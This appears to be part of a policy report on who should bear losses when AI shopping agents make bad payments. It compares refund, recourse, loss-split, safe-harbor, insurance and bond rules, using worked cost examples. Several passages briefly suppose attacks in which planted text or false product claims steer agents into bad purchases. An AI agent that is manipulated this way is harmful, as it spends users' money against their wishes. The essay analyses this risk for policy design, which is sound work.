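Payment firms already decide which legal businesses can get paid, and they don't always explain why. In May 2022, PayPal closed the account of Consortium News, a website critical of US foreign policy, and held $9,000 of its money. PayPal gave no reason, according to Literary Hub's *We were punished*. The site's editor believes the reason was its coverage of the war in Ukraine.

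Payment firms' written rules can be very broad. Amazon Pay's terms, as quoted by the free-speech group FIRE, prohibit goods or services that "would be generally offensive to others", such as "occult materials". A rule against "unsafe" agents could be just as vague, and a bank could use it to block an agent that moves customers' savings to a rival.

Payment firms can go further and tell a business how to run itself. In October 2021, Mastercard introduced rules that required websites selling adult content to, among other things, have effective policies against human trafficking and let Mastercard log in on request to see what was behind the paywall. This account comes from the *Mastercard Impact Report* by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, which opposes the rules. Mastercard could ask agent providers for similar access to test their agents, which might reveal problems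 that can't be found in payment records.

Merchants may have as much say as banks over which agents can buy things. Some participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable expected merchants, not consumers, to make that decision, and called this a form of private governance that could give large companies considerable market power. Chan and colleagues see a similar risk in systems for identifying agents, because a dominant company could shut out competitors by refusing to recognize their agents' IDs.

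Denton's plan works only if an excluded agent can't easily find another way to pay, which means competition would do little to limit payment firms' power to exclude agents. The fewer payment firms there are, the more effective the controls will be, and the more damage a mistaken or self-interested exclusion will do.

Denton suggests that a central bank could hold the emergency powers where financial stability is at risk, consumer regulators could oversee the registration of agents' wallets, and industry standards could cover the software connections. Alternatively, a new authority could do all three jobs. Banks and card networks would still run most of the checks, but they would not necessarily be in charge, and a developer whose agent lost access could appeal to a public body instead of a competitor.

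## Which loss rules would make firms watch agents without shutting them out?

A good loss rule for AI agents must give some firm a reason to catch bad payments and still leave that firm better off accepting agents than refusing them. There are seven main designs, and a rule can combine them.

| Design | Who has used or suggested it | Effect on monitoring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer pays | JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo, in their terms for outside agents | Weak, since the bank monitors mainly to keep its customers | The user can't inspect the agent's software |
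| The bank pays | Congress, for stolen cards; American Express, for some agents' errors | Strong, if the bank accepts agents at all | The bank may block agents |
| The bank refunds the user, then recovers from the agent provider | EU negotiators, for platforms that ignore known fraud | Strong for the provider, weaker for the bank | The provider may dispute the claim or be unable to pay |
| Fixed split | The UK, for scam refunds | Moderate for each firm | Each firm ignores the share of the loss it doesn't bear |
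| Liability shift to whoever skipped a safeguard | Card networks, for chips and 3-D Secure | Strong, but only for the stated safeguard | Losses move to whatever the safeguard misses |
| Safe harbor for registered agents with signed mandates | Industry participants have suggested certifying agents, which is a step toward it | Encourages registration and mandates but nothing more | An agent can follow a mandate and still buy badly |
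| Compulsory insurance or a bond | Participants at two industry meetings | Depends on whether the insurer can tell how careful the provider is | It can shut out small providers |

### What difference would a small fee make?

In the monitoring example, the bank earns 10 cents per agent payment, or $100,000 a year. If it bears the losses, its costs are at least $230,000, so it blocks agents.

Now suppose the bank can charge 15 cents more per payment, which raises its revenue to $250,000. If it bears the losses, it would lose $150,000 without monitoring, break even with basic monitoring and make $20,000 with thorough monitoring. It therefore admits agents and monitors them thoroughly. The fee has this effect only if the bank is liable, because a bank that charged the fee but left the losses with users would make $250,000 by not monitoring.

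Users could pay the fee, since each payment is worth $1 to them. But an agent looking for the lowest price might then switch to a cheaper route, such as x402, that offers no refunds. Merchants could pay through higher interchange, and they gain sales from agents. However, they can't see what the user asked for, so charging them would do little to reduce agents' errors.

The agent provider is probably the best party to charge, because it can make its agents more reliable. The fee could also depend on the provider's record. Suppose one provider's agents make one bad payment in 2,000 and another's make one in 500. A bank that bears every loss would choose basic monitoring for the first provider and thorough monitoring for the second. To break even, it would need an extra 5 cents per payment from the first provider and 21 cents from the second. Both providers would have a reason to reduce their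 errors, even though the bank refunds users.

### What does recourse against the provider add?

Under a recourse rule, the bank refunds the user promptly and then recovers the money from the provider if the agent caused the loss. Banks can arrange some of this themselves. FBT Gibbons points out that banks can't contract out of the federal consumer rules but can require their partners to reimburse them and to set aside reserves for that purpose.

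Suppose the provider has to repay the bank for all 1,000 bad payments in the example. The bank keeps its $100,000 and has no reason to block agents, but it also has no losses of its own to prevent. The provider now bears $400,000 of losses, but it can cut its total cost to $230,000 by paying the bank $150,000, or 15 cents per transaction, to monitor thoroughly. Recourse can therefore get agents both admitted and monitored, as the fee did. The contract would have to specify the checks and let the provider audit them, because the bank would no longer lose money by being careless.

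Recourse does better than the fee if the provider can prevent errors more cheaply than the bank. Suppose the provider can stop 700 of the 1,000 bad payments by spending $30,000 a year to build users' limits and lists of approved payees into its payment tokens. The other 300 would cost $120,000. Thorough monitoring by the bank would no longer be worth $150,000, but basic monitoring would cost $50,000 and prevent $60,000 of the remaining losses. The total cost would fall to $140,000, compared with $230,000 when the bank works alone.

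The table compares the results, leaving out the provider's own income from agents. The last row assumes that the bank and the provider each bear half of every loss and make no side deals.

| Rule | What the firms do | Bank | Provider | Users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | No monitoring | +$100,000 | $0 | +$600,000 | +$700,000 |
| Bank pays and earns 10 cents | Bank blocks agents | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
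| Bank pays and users pay 15 cents more | Bank monitors thoroughly | +$20,000 | $0 | +$850,000 | +$870,000 |
| Bank refunds and provider repays it | Provider enforces limits and buys basic monitoring | +$100,000 | −$140,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$960,000 |
| Bank and provider split losses equally | Provider enforces limits, bank doesn't monitor | +$40,000 | −$90,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$950,000 |

Under recourse, the provider would need about 14 cents per payment to cover its costs. A provider that charges a 4% fee on sales could easily afford this, since it would earn $8.72 on the average agent order in Forter's count. A provider that offers a free agent without a sales fee would have to cover the cost another way.

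Recourse depends on proof, and FBT Gibbons lists five records likely to decide disputes: the user's instruction, the permissions in force when the agent acted, how the agent made its choice, the merchant's terms, and the payment authorization. The provider is best placed to keep the first three. A recourse rule could therefore make the provider pay whenever it can't produce them, much as US law makes a bank pay if it can't prove that a consumer authorized a transfer. But as with the British cash machines, firms might then spend their money on winning disputes instead of preventing losses.

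Losses from vague instructions are harder to allocate. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. A provider that had to pay for every such disappointment might stop accepting open-ended requests. A rule could avoid this by limiting recourse to breaches of conditions that the user approved and the system recorded, as American Express does with its own promise. Some disappointed users would then get no refund.

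The rule would also have to override the liability caps in providers' contracts with users, or at least keep them from limiting what a bank can recover. FBT Gibbons expects some platforms to accept capped liability for agents' errors to win users' trust. In the example, where each loss is $400, a cap of $1,000 per payment would preserve the provider's incentive, but a cap of $100 would remove three-quarters of it.

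Recourse can't help a bank that doesn't know which company supplied the agent, which is a serious limit while most agent orders go through ordinary web pages.

### Would a fixed split be simpler?

The law firm Freshfields (2026) says the UK's scam-refund rule might show how regulators could allocate losses from AI agents' payments. But it warns that banks' total exposure could be large because agents can authorize so many payments so quickly.

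The UK rule splits refunds between the sending and receiving banks, and it probably helped to reduce scam losses in its first year. In Case A, neither bank necessarily knows the user's $400 limit, so copying the rule unchanged would leave out the firm that does know it.

Splitting losses equally between the bank and the agent provider works almost as well as recourse in the example, and nobody has to prove fault. The provider enforces limits because spending $30,000 to do so saves it $140,000. The bank then bears only $60,000 of losses, so it can afford to accept agents but not to monitor them. If the provider didn't enforce limits, monitoring and half the losses would together cost the bank at least $150,000, more than its $100,000 of revenue, so it would go back to blocking agents.

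### Should following a safeguard protect a firm?

A liability shift works well for a precaution that requires two firms to act, such as one where the provider sends the user's mandate and the bank reads it. If a firm that skips its part has to bear the resulting losses, both firms will comply, and no one has to decide what percentage of the losses each should bear. The rule still has to specify who pays when both firms comply and a bad payment gets through anyway. Criminals will also look for payments that the safeguard doesn't cover, as they did with chip cards.

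A safe harbor goes further and frees a firm from liability if it has taken certain steps. For example, a bank might owe nothing if the agent was registered and the payment matched a signed mandate. The bank in the monitoring example could then accept agents and keep its $100,000, but it would have no financial reason to check anything else. Yet a valid mandate can accompany a bad purchase, as Louck and colleagues found when false claims steered agents to more expensive products.

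Consumer advocates object to safe harbors more generally. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), in a letter to members of the House Financial Services Committee, urged Congress to reject requests for safe harbors and for sandboxes, which relax rules while firms test products. It argued that these exemptions encourage risky conduct and make the people harmed pay for it. The objection is weaker if the safe harbor protects only the bank, while the provider remains liable and the user still gets a refund.

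Some people at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium suggested that banks shouldn't be liable for AI incidents if they didn't know a third party was using agents. That would be one of the worst safe harbors, because a bank could qualify by not asking whether third parties use agents. US law on business wire transfers already creates a similar problem.

Under either a liability shift or a safe harbor, someone must decide which agents and safeguards qualify. Other participants at the symposium proposed an organization that would certify agents and audit them regularly, with restrictions on uncertified agents. Their model was the security standards that card networks already impose. Industry standards can change faster than laws, but the firms that write them may neglect consumers. Certification also has little effect without penalties.

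Congress is considering registration too. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would rely on the FTC to enforce its rules for agents and large platforms. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents to Amazon* relays a warning that this enforcement could be weak, because the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to fire heads of independent agencies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill also doesn't settle who pays when a registered agent acts without authority.

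### What if the provider can't pay?

Recourse is worth little against a company with no money. A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause also has too little reason to prevent it, because the firm can't lose more than it has. Shavell analyzed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a start-up's agent has a flaw that attackers could exploit with planted text. There is a one in ten chance this year of an attack that would cost users $5 million, and fixing the flaw would cost $200,000. The expected harm is $500,000, so the fix is worthwhile. But if the start-up has only $1 million, its own expected loss is $100,000, and it will leave the flaw in place. It also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, since most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

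Compulsory insurance can correct this. An insurer that covers the full $5 million would charge at least $500,000 if the flaw remained and much less if the start-up fixed it. The start-up would then save money by paying for the $200,000 fix.

However, the insurer must be able to tell whether the start-up has fixed the flaw. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way, and insurance may make things worse. An uninsured provider with $3 million would fix the flaw, because its expected loss is $300,000. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it would have no financial reason to do so. Insurers would therefore need to test agents or make providers bear part of each loss. They also have little claims history, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from many providers at once.

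A bond makes the provider put money at risk in advance. If the start-up had to post $2.5 million of its own money, its expected loss would be $250,000 and it would fix the flaw, even though the bond covers only half of the possible harm. But a start-up with $1 million can't post that much. Bonds can therefore exclude providers whose agents are worth having, as can any rule that requires firms to hold a minimum amount of money. A provider can instead buy a surety bond, in which another firm, the surety, promises to pay and can normally recover the money from the provider. The surety then has its own reason to check the provider.

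One participant at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium suggested that states license AI providers the way they license money transmitters and require surety bonds to cover consumers' losses. Others worried about the burden on start-ups. The association's paper notes that getting money-transmitter licenses in 49 states can cost $1 million or more and take two years.

The June 2026 roundtable held by Vanderbilt Law School and the Fintech Foundation, which Clifford Chance summarized, produced a narrower proposal that would require insurance or staking (putting up money that a firm forfeits if it breaks the rules) only for higher-value payments. For smaller payments, it would rely on openness about how the agent works. This would spare many small providers, but payment size is a poor measure of risk. One piece of planted text that tricked 10,000 agents into paying $45 each would cost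 users $450,000. It would make more sense to base the requirement on the total a provider's agents can spend in a day or a week.

These requirements matter most for smaller providers. Muse, Grok and ChatGPT placed 90% of the agent orders that Forter counted in Black Friday week, and the companies behind them can pay for ordinary losses. But if their contracts cap liability at $100, the result is much the same as if they couldn't pay. When someone runs an agent on their own computer, there is no separate provider to insure, so that person or the bank would have to bear the loss.

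### May a bank refuse a registered agent?

If banks can refuse any agent for any reason, a strict loss rule may just lead them to block more agents. But a duty to accept every registered agent needs to come with a way to cover the cost, such as charging a fee or recovering losses, because the bank in the example would otherwise lose $130,000 a year.

The AI AGENT Act would impose this kind of duty on large online platforms. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* explains that an Amazon customer could choose her own agent, and Amazon would have to deal with it on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms".

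A similar rule could let banks refuse an agent that has a high rate of bad payments, lacks a signed mandate or comes from a provider that can't cover its losses. It wouldn't let them refuse an agent for moving deposits to a rival. Banks would have to apply the same tests to their own agents, and regulators would have to review fees, since a fee of $2 per payment would keep agents out as effectively as a ban.

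Refund rules make banks pay only for the bad payments they miss, so banks also need a reason to avoid blocking legitimate ones. The National Consumer Law Center cites a 2022 order in which the CFPB made Wells Fargo pay $160 million to more than one million people for wrongly freezing or closing accounts, relying largely on an automated fraud detector. The center wants clear procedures and deadlines for returning customers' money. When a bank refuses an agent's payment, a rule could require the bank to explain why and let the user approve the payment herself.

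Website and app design could help with this. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* summarizes Christoph Busch's proposal that EU law require standard software connections through which agents can buy, cancel and withdraw from purchases, with confirmation built in. The European Commission proposed its Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues' (2026) first commentary on the proposal, leaves open whether it would protect consumers who use agents.

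### How could a regulator test a rule?

Some participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that regulators could get the best behavior from firms by shifting liability. Others warned that early answers might become permanent. UK Finance's *Response to call for views* (2025) called liability for agents unclear but also warned against premature guidance. A temporary trial would respond to both concerns.

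The UK could run such an experiment. HM Treasury has asked whether its rules on liability for unauthorized payments need updating for agents, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, said in March that it would consider new rules (Payment Expert, 2026). The FCA also runs a live-testing program with real customers and payments, which the Vanderbilt roundtable identified as a way to experiment.

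A trial could start with banks and providers that agree to guarantee refunds to users. The regulator would randomly assign each bank to start with either recourse or an equal split, and switch them after six months. This would give the trial a comparison group, which the UK's scam-refund rule lacked. The rule would have to vary by bank rather than by payment, because a bank decides how much to spend on monitoring for all its customers at once.

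If one agent payment in 1,000 is bad, the trial would need about 47,000 payments under each rule to detect a halving of that rate, and about 350,000 to detect a fall of one-fifth. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, and they assume that bad payments occur independently. In practice, one attack can hit many agents at once, and a bank's customers all rely on the same checks, so a real trial would need more payments and many banks.

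The regulator should count losses by the date of payment and record how much each firm spends on monitoring. It should also measure how often banks refuse agents or block legitimate purchases, since a bank could reduce its losses to zero by blocking every agent. It should track how many users move to agents or payment methods outside the trial, because a rule may seem to reduce losses when it has only moved them there.
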